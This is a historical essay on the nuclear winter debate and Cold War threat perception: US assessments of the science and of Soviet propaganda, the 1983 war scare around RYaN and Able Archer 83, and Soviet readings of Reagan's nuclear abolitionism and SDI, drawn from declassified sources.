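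In February 2025 the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service included the claim in its annual report, in a section on Russian propaganda. The service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream* presents it as established fact, writing that "It has since been revealed" that a KGB campaign sparked the debate to keep the Pershing missiles out of Europe. The service does not say who revealed this and cites no document or witness. It adds that the Western scientists who spread the idea were probably unaware of its KGB origins. It also writes that nuclear winter prepared the ground for the protests against the missiles, although the protests had begun well before the nuclear winter debate.

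The Estonian report should not count as a second source for Tretyakov's story. Its phrase "has since been revealed" suggests that the Estonians were relying on something already public, and its detail about the Pershings matches his account. They may hold files that they cannot publish, but they have offered no new evidence.

The report was mainly about a different claim. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service said it had information that the Kremlin planned to revive fear of nuclear winter in the United States in 2025 to weaken support for military aid to Ukraine. The plan involved YouTube, podcasts, and, if possible, well-known American science communicators. Vladimir Pozner, a broadcaster who had explained Soviet policy to American viewers in the 1980s and was about to turn 91, had offered to take part in new televised debates. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but a foreign intelligence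 service might really know such a thing, and whether it is true does not depend on who first thought of nuclear winter.

News coverage has blurred the history further. The online outlet Semafor, in *Russia to target Americans with 'nuclear winter' propaganda, Estonia intelligence says* (Hammer, 2025), cited a declassified CIA study and reported that the KGB had tried to use nuclear winter to get Western arsenals reduced. That is much closer to the evidence than the claim that the KGB invented the idea. But if Hammer meant the 1984 assessment, the American agencies had described a campaign by Velikhov, his fellow scientists and the Soviet media, and had not attributed it to the KGB.

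## Why did Western governments discount Soviet warnings of nuclear winter?

The American government had good reason to give the Soviet warnings little weight as evidence. Soviet scientists had borrowed their data, kept quiet about their errors and drawn the conclusions that suited Moscow. But the hypothesis was American, and scientists at one of the government's own weapons laboratories thought it might be right. Officials had to judge both whether burning cities would chill the Earth and whether Soviet leaders believed it would. Some let their distrust of Moscow affect how they handled the science. Officials also had a strategic reason to resist the hypothesis, because it made NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons less believable.

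### The science as Washington saw it

The Pentagon's experts had not thought of the smoke. Burr (2024), in *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War*, a collection of declassified American papers, quotes an adviser to the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who thought his department and scientists in general "ought to be a bit chagrined". The physicist Harold Brode had been working since at least 1981 on how to predict fires after a nuclear explosion, but his aim was to estimate the damage they would do at the target. Military officials eventually left his fire models out of their war plans, mainly because they could reach the required level of damage without counting fire.

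In August 1983, four months before the TTAPS paper appeared in Science, the Livermore laboratory finished its own study. Its scientists assumed a war of 5,300 megatons and calculated that land in the Northern Hemisphere would cool by 5 to 10 °C on average, and by up to 30 °C in places. They described this as in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS. They also admitted that their assumption that the air would clean itself at the normal rate was "clearly not valid". Livermore designed nuclear weapons, so its staff had no professional interest in finding them too dangerous to use. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, wanted to refute the theory but conceded in print that he could not exclude it.

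The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency was at first reluctant to pay for a large research effort, but by February 1984 it had a programme. Lunn, the official who co-ordinated it, summed up the problem on one slide of the briefing *Global Effects of Nuclear War* as "very large uncertainties in critical parameters" and "serious potential for severe consequences". A diagram in the same briefing labelled the chilled air near the ground "atmospheric trauma". Lunn had some reason to stress the danger, with a research programme to fund, but gave the uncertainties equal space.

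Reagan took the idea seriously too. On 14 February 1984 he privately told Neil Kinnock, the leader of Britain's Labour opposition, that a nuclear winter was "theoretically possible". A year later he went further in public, recalling the Tambora eruption and the famines that followed and asking, "if one volcano can do that, what are we talking about" in a full nuclear exchange.

The Pentagon had also paid for an outside study by the National Academy of Sciences, which published it in December 1984. The Academy's committee considered a war of 6,500 megatons, about half the world's stockpile. It found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, unless some effects proved to be near the mild end of their range or the committee had overlooked something that would soften them. It declined to give firm temperatures. Joseph Knox, who ran atmospheric research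 at Livermore, told colleagues he was relieved the report was as good as it was, though he thought it slightly played down the uncertainty about smoke.

Weinberger (1985) set out the official position for Congress in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*. He said a major nuclear war might cool at least the northern middle latitudes, but that the amount, duration and extent of the cooling were "beyond our ability to predict, even in gross terms". He quoted a Pentagon advisory panel that thought the evidence ruled out neither a war with no lasting climatic effect nor one followed by months of frost. His best new evidence was Small and Bush's low estimate of smoke from fires outside cities. For 3,500 hypothetical targets, they calculated about 30 times less smoke in July than TTAPS had assumed, and almost 300 times less in January. This was a serious objection to the TTAPS figures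 for forests and grassland, but it did not address the smoke from cities.

Congress had asked the Pentagon for a thorough evaluation of what nuclear winter meant for targeting, procurement, arms control and civil defence. The Pentagon's report was 17 pages long, and William Cohen, the Republican senator behind the request, said it could hardly have been thorough at that length. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, called the report "mostly mush".

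In 1988 the government published the Committee on Interagency Radiation Research and Policy Coordination's *Review of SCOPE 28 Report on Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*. For this review of the effects on food, a panel of agricultural scientists checked a large international study from 1985 and ran its own growth models for maize and soybeans. The panel agreed that a temperature drop of 5 to 15 °C, even a short one, could destroy or severely reduce crops across the northern middle latitudes for at least the first season.

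The panel also wrote that the international study's worst case might be "a gross underestimation" of the harm to people. It was mostly worried about the loss of fuel, fertiliser, transport and markets, which could stop farming even if the weather stayed normal, though Burr presents the remark as a finding about the atmosphere. William Graham, who had succeeded Keyworth, forwarded the review with a letter pointing out that the panel had not checked the international study's data, which scientists had since acknowledged were faulty. He added that approving the method did not mean endorsing the conclusions. The same year, an expert group reporting to the United Nations (1988) was less guarded, and thought the remaining uncertainties were unlikely to overturn its conclusion that a major nuclear war carried a high risk of disrupting the environment worldwide.

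The government was somewhat more worried in private than it admitted, though it hid little. Lunn presented the danger alongside the uncertainty, while Weinberger spent pages on the uncertainty and a few sentences on the danger. But Weinberger also reprinted the Academy's warning at length, and Reagan had already spoken more dramatically in public than anyone at the Pentagon. By May 1985, some of the government's scientists were becoming less alarmed, as Livermore's newer models gave milder results.

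The gap between internal concern and milder public statements was widest on what nuclear winter would mean for policy. Weinberger told Congress that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) saw no reason yet to change civil defence. Pentagon consultants, in a study that did not represent official policy, doubted that civil defence planning would work in a long period of cold. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, a FEMA spokesman acknowledged that the agency "has not gone into the long-range implications".

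### What the analysts knew about Moscow

The CIA prepared the December 1984 assessment with the intelligence branches of the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. The analysts' scientific and diplomatic contacts could describe Soviet computers, institutes and rivalries in detail, but the analysts acknowledged that these contacts could not tell them what the Politburo said in private. Their judgement that Soviet officials believed much less than they said therefore applies mainly to the scientists.

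The analysts forecast that nuclear winter research alone would not change Soviet nuclear forces, because the evidence was not yet convincing and, "more important", Soviet leaders could see no sign that the United States was changing its own forces in response. Three months later Weinberger told Congress that large unilateral American cuts would raise the risk of attack "in the absence of any indication" that Moscow was taking similar steps. Each side could thus justify its inaction by the other's, and would have behaved the same way if both had been badly frightened.

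The analysts thought that Soviet leaders, if briefed, would have much the same scientific picture as American leaders. The Soviets had extra reason to worry because prevailing winds would bring smoke from America and Europe over the Soviet Union sooner than they would carry Soviet smoke to the United States, and because Soviet crops were less varied and grew in a smaller area. The analysts named some signs that would show real concern, such as larger food reserves.

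Soviet leaders also had a motive to disbelieve the nuclear winter theory. Their war plans called for massive early strikes, which could freeze the Soviet Union even if most of the warheads fell on America. The analysts expected Soviet officials to respond by demanding "exceptionally high standards of scientific proof", which researchers probably could not meet.

Washington, like Moscow, had a strategic interest in whether people accepted nuclear winter. NATO's strategy of flexible response allowed it to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. Jeremiah Gertler of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, argued in January 1985 that wide acceptance of nuclear winter would give the allies "much greater reason to doubt our willingness to defend them with nuclear weapons". A threat to use those weapons is hard to believe if doing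 so would freeze one's own farmland. CIA analysts also wrote that a low threshold for nuclear winter could undermine flexible response. Weinberger put off any change of policy until scientists could make reliable predictions, which he did not expect soon.

### Weinberger's conclusion and Sagan's

Weinberger argued that nuclear winter "only strengthen[ed]" the need to prevent nuclear war, and that existing policy was the way to do it. Nobody could be sure that Soviet leaders expected a climatic disaster, so America still needed forces to deter them from attacking. Newer weapons were more accurate, so they could destroy the same targets with smaller explosions and start fewer fires. He said that over about 20 years the number of American weapons had fallen by some 30 per cent and their total yield by nearly a factor of four, and that a freeze would end that trend. He also argued that SDI would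 destroy warheads before they reached any city, and that even a single layer of defence might protect the climate better than any cuts Moscow was likely to accept soon.

The argument is suspicious because it uses a new and frightening discovery to support every programme the Pentagon already had, but parts of it are good. A danger restrains only people who believe in it, so what Moscow thought did matter for deterrence. Smaller explosions would also probably start fewer fires.

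The argument for SDI is much weaker. The CIA's analysts had concluded that a Soviet missile defence that could prevent nuclear winter would need to be "much more extensive", cover the cities and let fewer warheads through. The same would hold for an American defence. If it stopped 90 per cent of 10,000 warheads, 1,000 would arrive, as many as burned 100 cities in the TTAPS study. Weinberger's assurance that America did not target civilians does not help much either, because many military and industrial targets lie in or near towns. MacCracken's colleagues were studying how that would affect the number of fires.

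Sagan used the same findings to argue for deep cuts. He thought there was a rough threshold number of warheads above which a war would cause the climatic catastrophe. With arsenals that large, an attacker who destroyed every enemy missile would still ruin his own country, so the extra warheads added danger but no power a sane government could use. Cutting arsenals below the threshold would ensure that even an accidental war could not cause the catastrophe. Time reported that he wanted to reduce the two superpowers' warheads from 17,000 to fewer than 1,000, and that he rejected both a freeze and total disarmament as the goal.

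Sagan's call for deep cuts conflicted with Moscow's programme. Velikhov had called for a freeze, which would have left the Soviet arsenal intact, and the CIA expected Moscow to keep opposing deep cuts in its large missiles. Sagan praised Soviet colleagues too generously, but his conclusion was as awkward for the Soviet General Staff as for the Pentagon.

Sagan's threshold was the weak point in his argument. The CIA's analysts objected that one more warhead would not suddenly tip the climate into nuclear winter in the way that water boils at a definite temperature. The effects would worsen gradually and depend on the smoke, and therefore on the season and how well the targets burned. TTAPS had simulated a small nuclear winter with exactly 1,000 warheads, all aimed at cities, so a ceiling just below that number would not rule one out. Very small arsenals would also make hidden weapons more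 valuable, as McCloy had told Khrushchev. Still, if there is a threshold near Sagan's figure, 17,000 warheads were far above it. Doubts about the exact number therefore weaken his case for that target more than his case for moving towards it.

Carl Sagan and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, argued over nuclear winter at a House of Representatives hearing on 14 March 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, Sagan said he would give the Pentagon's work a D, or perhaps a C minus if he was in a good mood. Perle replied that he had not heard a word of science from Sagan. When Sagan proposed that Americans and Soviets study nuclear winter together, Perle refused, saying that Soviet scientists tainted their findings with politics.

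### Messenger and message

Perle was right about the Soviet papers, but that was a poor reason to refuse joint work. Americans could have used it to check the inputs and run both countries' models on the same numbers. Weinberger had just written that all the nuclear powers should share an understanding of the problem. If nuclear winter was real and Soviet leaders did not believe in it, America would have been safer if research they trusted had persuaded them. Moscow had shown no interest in comparing models and might well have refused too, but Washington would have lost little by offering.

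Moscow would have been equally eager to exploit nuclear winter whether the hypothesis was true or false, so proof that it did so does not show whether cities would burn or soot would rise. If an official thought nuclear winter 40 per cent likely on the American evidence, and then learned that Soviet scientists would have announced confirmation whatever they found, he should still think it 40 per cent likely, because their announcement is not evidence for or against the theory.

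In writing, at least, the American government mostly kept the scientific question separate from Soviet conduct, as it should have. The CIA declined to judge the science. Weinberger's technical objections were about smoke, rain and models, and he discussed Soviet conduct separately, at the end, though there he complained that it was hard to tell Soviet "scientific workers and propagandists" apart.

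Critics at home more freely confused the question of whether the theory was right with the question of who was promoting it, in this case Americans. A sceptical article in the magazine Reason in May 1985, also called *Nuclear winter*, described Sagan as the theory's "leading prophet" and noted that the organisers of the 1983 Washington conference had hired a public relations firm that April. The hiring was real, but it had no bearing on how much sunlight the smoke would block. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supported arms control but rejected the science on its merits. He severely criticised the TTAPS methods and thought the group had published too soon.

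It is harder to establish whether suspicion slowed the research. Pentagon spending on it rose from $400,000 in the 1983 financial year to $1.5 million in 1985, with $2.5 million planned for 1986, and the Department of Energy was spending about $2 million a year. But an interagency committee had considered a programme of $50 million over five years, and the agencies cut it to a few million in new money with no further commitment. Burr adds that two of the TTAPS authors, who worked for NASA, came under some pressure there not to present their results, and that some officials saw the theory as a device for promoting arms control. It is therefore plausible that politics reduced the research's funding somewhat, though the politics were mostly American.

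Suspicion of Moscow had a small, direct financial cost. Lunn's budget for 1984 set aside $200,000 for a contract on the "Soviet view", perhaps the one that paid for Goure's studies, and $40,000 for work on how smoke and dust would spread around the globe.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) found that government interest in nuclear winter, as far as the public record shows, stayed low even after scientists revived the subject in the 2000s. Soviet propaganda cannot explain this, because the Soviet Union had been gone for years. A likelier cause is that nuclear war planners could do their work without resolving the scientific question, which is also why they had left the fire damage Brode studied out of the war plans.

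## Did Soviet leaders fear nuclear war?

Soviet leaders almost certainly dreaded what a nuclear war would do to their country, but it is much less certain that they expected the United States to start one. Yuri Andropov took that possibility seriously in the early 1980s, as did parts of the KGB and the armed forces, though there is little evidence that the Politburo ever thought an attack was imminent. Historians can now see more of the leadership's thinking than CIA analysts could in 1984, because they have interviews, East European archives and released American documents.

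Horror of nuclear war and fear of an American first strike lead to different conduct. A leader who only dreads the destruction has every reason to avoid war, while one who thinks the enemy is about to attack may want to strike first. The two fears are easy to confuse because a frightened leader may express both in the same speech.

Some Soviet warnings were about war by accident. Jones (2019) reports in *Is the Possibility of a Third World War Real?* that in January 1983 Andropov told Hans-Jochen Vogel, a former mayor of West Berlin, that a drunken American sergeant might be sitting at the nuclear button. In June he warned the American envoy Averell Harriman four times about war through miscalculation. He did not accuse Washington of planning an attack. He was speaking to foreigners both times, so the remarks prove little about his private views.

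### Brezhnev at the button

From 1990 on, a team working for a Pentagon contractor asked former Soviet officials what they had believed during the Cold War. For *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the team interviewed Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, Lieutenant General Gelii Batenin and other officers and specialists, as well as two senior members of the Carter administration. The person they interviewed most often was General Andrian Danilevich, who had been the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis, compares the testimony with American intelligence estimates from the same years.

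The best-known story comes from a 1972 command exercise, recounted in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Kremlin leaders heard a briefing on a hypothetical American attack that would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industrial capacity. When officers asked Leonid Brezhnev to push a button, he "trembled" and asked his defence minister, Andrei Grechko, "this is definitely an exercise?"

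One general who was present told this story about 20 years later, and no other account confirms it. It is still believable, because most people who had just heard those figures would hesitate to press the button. The story shows that Brezhnev was appalled by nuclear war, but not that he expected the Americans to attack, because the briefers had assumed an attack in order to calculate the damage.

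According to the History News Network's summary, the study found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike. Yet Danilevich told the interviewers that, although he vividly remembered a "period of great tension" in 1983, "no one believed there was a real likelihood" of a nuclear strike. Both accounts can be true if Soviet officers feared what the United States would soon be able to do. They thought that two accurate new American missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5, could destroy most of the Soviet missile force on the ground, and that Reagan's planned missile defence might then stop the rest.

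### Public promises and war plans

In a speech at Tula in January 1977, Brezhnev denied that the Soviet Union was seeking the superiority it would need for a first strike. In June 1982 the Soviet Union pledged never to use nuclear weapons first.

Soviet officers were planning to fight with nuclear weapons. Files that the East German army left behind in 1990 describe exercises in which Warsaw Pact forces answered a simulated NATO attack by advancing into West Germany, supported by nuclear strikes. In November 2025 the National Security Archive published a CIA study that drew on secret Pact military writings. Its analysts concluded that Soviet planners believed the first massed strike would give "a decisive, potentially war-winning advantage" and therefore had "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale", which left little room for a limited nuclear war.

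A government can dread nuclear war and still plan to strike first. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if it were hit first, but 70 if it struck first, because it would destroy some enemy missiles before launch. If the chance that the enemy is about to attack is *p*, the expected damage is 100 × *p* from waiting and 70 from striking. Striking first reduces the expected damage only if *p* is above 70 per cent. If striking first would cut the damage to 40, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. A leader in this position badly needs to know *p*, because overestimating or underestimating it could kill millions.

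In an appendix to the study, the CIA's analysts applied similar reasoning to NATO's new Pershing II missiles, which could reach their targets very quickly. They thought the missiles gave Moscow another incentive to strike as soon as it judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons.

Soviet officers were preparing for pre-emption, which is still first use, so their plans contradicted the 1982 no-first-use pledge. The pledge may still have described what the political leaders hoped to do, and only they could order a strike. But no foreign government could have relied on it, because they could have changed their minds in minutes.

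The plans also affected how Soviet officers saw NATO. They planned to launch a pre-emptive attack from a large training exercise, and when they practised defence they assumed NATO would begin the same way. In 1968 the Soviet Union had used exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia. The older commanders had also lived through the German surprise attack of 1941.

### How RYaN worked

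In his secret talk to KGB officers in March 1981, which Jones found in the former KGB archive in Kyiv, Andropov also announced RYaN, a programme for detecting a surprise attack. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Andropov told the officers that foreign intelligence must not miss an enemy's "preparations for a nuclear strike".

The planners began by listing signs that a Western government might be preparing for war, and the final list had 292 items. Soviet intelligence would look for unusually full car parks at government buildings, protective suits for soldiers, new activity at blood banks, the removal of museum collections, the transfer of large assets to neutral countries and the mass slaughter of livestock.

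In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent some stations abroad a top-secret directive with seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers were to watch the people who would decide on nuclear war, their workplaces and the shelters they might use, as well as the heads of churches and banks. They would report to Moscow, where the KGB created 300 posts to transmit and evaluate the information. Computers would eventually combine the reports and estimate the danger.

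Long lists of weak indicators produce many false alarms. If each of the 292 signs had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a week when nobody was planning an attack, about 15 would appear in such a week. An analyst needs to know that normal number before he can tell whether a week's count is unusual.

The KGB's reporting practices made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer at its London station who secretly worked for the British, said that stations had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. His station ignored the requests until it became clear that Moscow was serious, then sent reports that he later thought might have fed the alarm. Headquarters could take such reports as confirmation and demand more, while the officers who wrote them took the demands as proof that Moscow knew something.

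Simon Miles, a historian at Duke University, doubts that RYaN mattered much in 1983. His paper *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) uses East German and Czechoslovak files to show that RYaN was still mostly a research project on computer analysis. The intelligence services did not agree on the final indicators until 1986. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions "have yet to be taken". Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, called the project a "burdensome waste of time".

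Miles is convincing about the computers, but the stations already had their instructions by then, and officers could alarm one another without a computer. RYaN is also fairly good evidence that Andropov was worried, because the KGB kept it secret and so could not have used it to impress Western voters. A secret programme may still serve purposes at home, though, and Gordievsky himself suspected "some kind of internal political ploy".

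### Able Archer 83

Every autumn NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters exchanged messages and almost no troops moved. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany on 4 November, using chemical weapons. NATO responded with a few nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe and, when these failed to stop the advance, launched an all-out attack.

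That year NATO used substantially different message formats and procedures. It also simulated a step-by-step rise from normal readiness to full alert, whereas in earlier years the forces had started at full alert. Soviet listeners therefore heard something closer to a real mobilisation.

The Soviet reaction was unusual. The State Department's official history of the period describes more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert and moved nuclear weapons to some units by helicopter. From 4 to 10 November they suspended nearly all flights except intelligence flights, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. On 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters told its stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases.

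On 5 November, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, learned that each fighter-bomber regiment in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron and hold it at 30 minutes' notice. If the order applied everywhere, that meant at least 108 aircraft. His commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces, and Perroots said there was not enough evidence to justify it. He did not learn until December that the alert in Poland had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In a memorandum of January 1989, published by the State Department, he wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given if he had known.

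The dates of Able Archer 83 are disputed. A British report dated the exercise to 2–11 November, Perroots remembered it starting on 3 November, and American investigators later gave 7–11 November. In a letter to the journal Survival, Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) cites a US Air Force report to dispute the longer date range. If the later start is right, Soviet aircraft went on alert several days before the exercise began. That would fit a precaution against an exercise the Soviets knew was coming better than panic over what they heard during it.

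### The American verdicts

In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies strongly believed that Soviet leaders saw no "genuine danger of imminent conflict" (Director of Central Intelligence, *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities*, 1984). They thought Moscow was spreading war talk mainly to discredit American policy and encourage peace movements. They reasoned that if Moscow had really feared an attack, it would have put more than selected air units on alert.

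The agencies' conclusion was too confident given how little they knew. They acknowledged that they were unsure how the Politburo saw the United States or made its decisions, and that they had not yet studied in detail how Moscow might have interpreted recent NATO exercises.

William Casey, the CIA's director, was more inclined to think the fear genuine. In a memorandum that the National Security Archive (2013) published, he argued that some Soviet military measures required too much sacrifice to be just for show. In the spring of 1984, for example, the Soviet army did not send its trucks to help with the harvest, apparently for the first time since the Second World War. The Soviet Union could have frightened Western voters without keeping trucks from the harvest. Reagan read the indicators and wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat".

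Perroots's 1989 memorandum led to a much longer inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which conducted more than 75 interviews and read hundreds of documents. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), its report, concluded that Soviet leaders had thought an American first strike was becoming more likely, and that the agencies had explained away facts that did not fit their view. The board had the advantage of documents that the agencies had not seen, which Gordievsky brought when he defected in 1985. It was more cautious about Able Archer itself, writing that Soviet commanders "may have been seriously concerned" but that the depth of their concern was "difficult to gauge".

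Two officials who replied to Perroots for the CIA offered less alarming explanations. Andropov may have exaggerated the threat in 1982 and 1983 because he needed the army's support to become and remain leader. Some analysts also believed Moscow wanted Washington to notice the alerts and soften its policy.

The second explanation fits November 1983 badly. According to the board, commanders ordered many of the measures to be taken secretly, and the Americans learned the full extent of the alert only two weeks after the exercise. Measures that the Americans did not notice would have been of little use as a demonstration, though Soviet commanders may have expected the Americans to overhear more than they did. Andropov's need for military support is harder to rule out, because the alert could have pleased the generals even if no foreigner saw it.

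The air alert suggests that Soviet commanders thought an attack possible, but not that they thought it likely. A commander who put the chance of an attack at only 1 per cent would still have good reason to arm some aircraft, since the precaution is a small one and he would lose them all on the ground if an attack caught them unready.

### Miles against the war scare

Miles argues that Soviet leaders never believed Able Archer was cover for an attack and never considered striking first. His best evidence is what the Politburo did that autumn. It held an emergency meeting the day after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. But at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. On 24 November it decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into their airspace. Leaders who thought they had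 just escaped a nuclear attack would hardly have spent those meetings this way. Andropov was too ill to attend in this period, but his security detail recalled no emergency visits to his bedside.

Warsaw Pact intelligence also understood the exercise well. East German officers knew the script in advance and wrote that the nuclear phase was included for the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. Batenin recalled that the Soviets monitored NATO's channels for nuclear orders every hour and thought they would recognise a real order.

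Miles finds the same calm in the response to a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites appeared to detect an American missile launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed it, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Their response is harder to interpret than Miles suggests, since the satellite system was only a year old and the officers may have feared an American attack but doubted the warning.

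Miles is less persuasive about how the air alert ended. He writes that the Warsaw Pact lifted it on 9 November, just as NATO began its simulated nuclear strikes, which would be very odd if anyone feared a real strike. But he relies on later writers and a 2007 interview. The advisory board, which had access to secret American intelligence, found that nearly all flying remained suspended until 10 November and that training returned to normal on the 11th. If the board is right, the aircraft were still standing ready during the simulated strikes, and one of Miles's best arguments fails.

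He also says that the claims that war nearly broke out rest directly or indirectly on Gordievsky. That is largely true of the supposed panic at KGB headquarters. But Gordievsky knew nothing about the air alert, which American listening stations detected.

### Releases and arguments since 2021

The State Department published Perroots's memorandum in February 2021. The journalist Fred Kaplan responded in *Apocalypse Averted* (Kaplan, 2021) that the superpowers had come closer to nuclear war than historians had known. A month later Miles restated his case in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021). *Article Review 1024* (Torigian, 2021), a review of Miles's earlier article, begins with other famous Cold War stories that are probably untrue, such as Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations.

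The new documents support Kaplan only in part. They show that some Soviet aircraft were readier for nuclear war than the public had known, but they contain nothing from the Politburo or the Soviet high command explaining why. The State Department's historians concluded that the evidence did not show whether Soviet leaders had really expected an American first strike. They also warned that later accounts tend to merge the Soviet reaction to Able Archer with Moscow's wider war talk about the missiles in Europe.

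The department later removed the 15 pages containing Perroots's memorandum from its online history. A court had allowed the CIA to withhold the original, and the department told the Washington Post that it did not have to announce the change. The National Security Archive republished the pages in November 2025, along with the CIA study of Soviet doctrine and part of a February 1984 article from a confidential Soviet military journal.

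Colonel L. V. Levadov wrote in the article that NATO's 1983 exercises had been so large and realistic that "it was difficult to catch the difference" between training and preparations for aggression. The journal was for Soviet officers, so he was not trying to frighten Western voters, but he may have been trying to keep his readers alert, and he began by quoting the defence minister making the same point. In the CIA study, analysts who had seen far more secret material admitted that they did not know how far the war scare "represented a real fear of imminent nuclear war".

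### What kind of evidence is best?

Documents from the time are the best evidence of what people did. They show that RYaN existed, that Soviet aircraft went on alert and that the Politburo discussed other things. They reveal less about what leaders thought, partly because the KGB's central archive in Moscow remains closed.

Historians can also read the same document in opposite ways. In July 1981 Andropov told the Stasi chief, Erich Mielke, that the Americans were preparing for war but were unwilling to start one. Miles takes this as evidence that Andropov did not expect an attack. Jones quotes one more sentence, "Maybe I am wrong", and takes it as evidence that he thought an attack possible. Miles has the better reading of what Andropov expected, but people build warning systems in case their expectations are wrong.

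The interviews add detail about motives and mood but are less reliable. Akhromeev called Gordievsky's story a set of "self-serving falsifications", and several other officers denied that there had been a war scare. The officers were in a position to know, but a retired commander has reason to deny that his staff nearly misread an exercise. Gordievsky had reason to exaggerate because his importance in the West depended on what he had revealed. The denials carry more weight because they come from several institutions and are consistent with the Politburo's agenda.

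Memoirs have similar problems, and historians sometimes quote them selectively. Miles cites Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who wrote that the leaders he served did not expect a sudden American attack. But Dobrynin made a "probable exception" of Andropov, who had told him privately that Reagan was unpredictable and that they should expect anything from him. This is only one man's recollection, but it fits what Andropov told the KGB in 1981.

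Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, may have judged the mood better than any other American at the time. In December 1983 he passed on an American academic's report that Soviet officials were "literally obsessed by fear of war". But in January he concluded that the leaders were "not overly nervous" about an immediate clash. He thought they were very nervous that the military balance would shift decisively against them within five or ten years.

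## How did Moscow read Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons?

Reagan also said he dreaded nuclear war, and Soviet leaders doubted him as much as many of his officials doubted them. He very probably meant it. But Moscow saw him buying accurate new missiles and planning a missile shield, which a president who wanted to be able to strike first would also have done. By the end of 1986, Gorbachev seems to have accepted that Reagan himself might want to abolish nuclear weapons, but he rightly doubted that the American government would let him do it.

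### An abolitionist who built missiles

Paul Lettow, an American lawyer who later served on the National Security Council staff, argued in a 2005 book that Reagan sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. According to the Wilson Center, he interviewed four of Reagan's six national security advisers, both his ambassadors to Moscow and both his defence secretaries, and quoted many previously unpublished documents.

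*President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Lettow, 2006) traces Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons to 1945. That December Reagan, then a film actor and a liberal Democrat, planned to read a poem at an anti-nuclear rally in Hollywood, but his studio told him his contract forbade it. He still opposed the bomb after most of his other political views had changed. As governor of California he often told his aides that nuclear weapons should be abolished. He also came to think that the biblical story of Armageddon foretold a nuclear war, though he believed people could still avoid it.

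Lettow argues that Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons drove the American build-up, a link that a Harvard Law School profile of Lettow (2005) called paradoxical. As early as 1963, Reagan said that the Soviet Union could neither afford an arms race nor keep up with American technology. He believed that if the United States raced hard enough, Moscow would have to agree to deep cuts, and he intended those cuts to continue until no nuclear weapons were left. SDI served the same purpose. Reagan thought a working defence would make every nuclear weapon negotiable, and that all countries could then share it as protection against anyone who rebuilt the bomb.

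Lettow admires Reagan, and many of his witnesses had worked for Reagan. But most of Reagan's advisers thought abolition unfeasible and unwise, and only Shultz, the secretary of state, sympathised. The opponents had little reason to invent a belief of Reagan's that they had spent years trying to talk him out of. In January 1986, Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials treated the plan as pure propaganda, according to documents that the National Security Archive posted in 2016, but Reagan welcomed it.

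Soviet leaders could not see most of this evidence. They had Reagan's speeches, which condemned both their system and nuclear weapons, and his military budget. The budget could not show whether he wanted superiority or leverage for abolition, because either aim would have called for much the same missiles. *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov* describes Andropov as always distrusting Reagan and thinking agreement impossible while Reagan held office.

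### A leaky shield

On 27 March 1983, four days after Reagan announced his missile defence programme, Pravda printed an interview in which Andropov accused him of seeking the ability to strike first. Andropov said the defence would leave Soviet forces unable to strike back. In a summary of the interview, the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1983), American diplomats called its tone the sharpest from the top Soviet leader for some time and attributed this partly to irritation with an earlier speech and defensiveness about the SS-20s. They did not discuss whether the charge made sense.

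Moscow's fear that the shield would help an American first strike made sense even if the shield worked badly. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 warheads and the American shield stops 60 per cent of those that arrive. If Moscow attacks first with everything, 400 get through, so the shield saves very little. If the Americans attack first and destroy 900 on the ground, Moscow can fire back only 100, and 40 get through.

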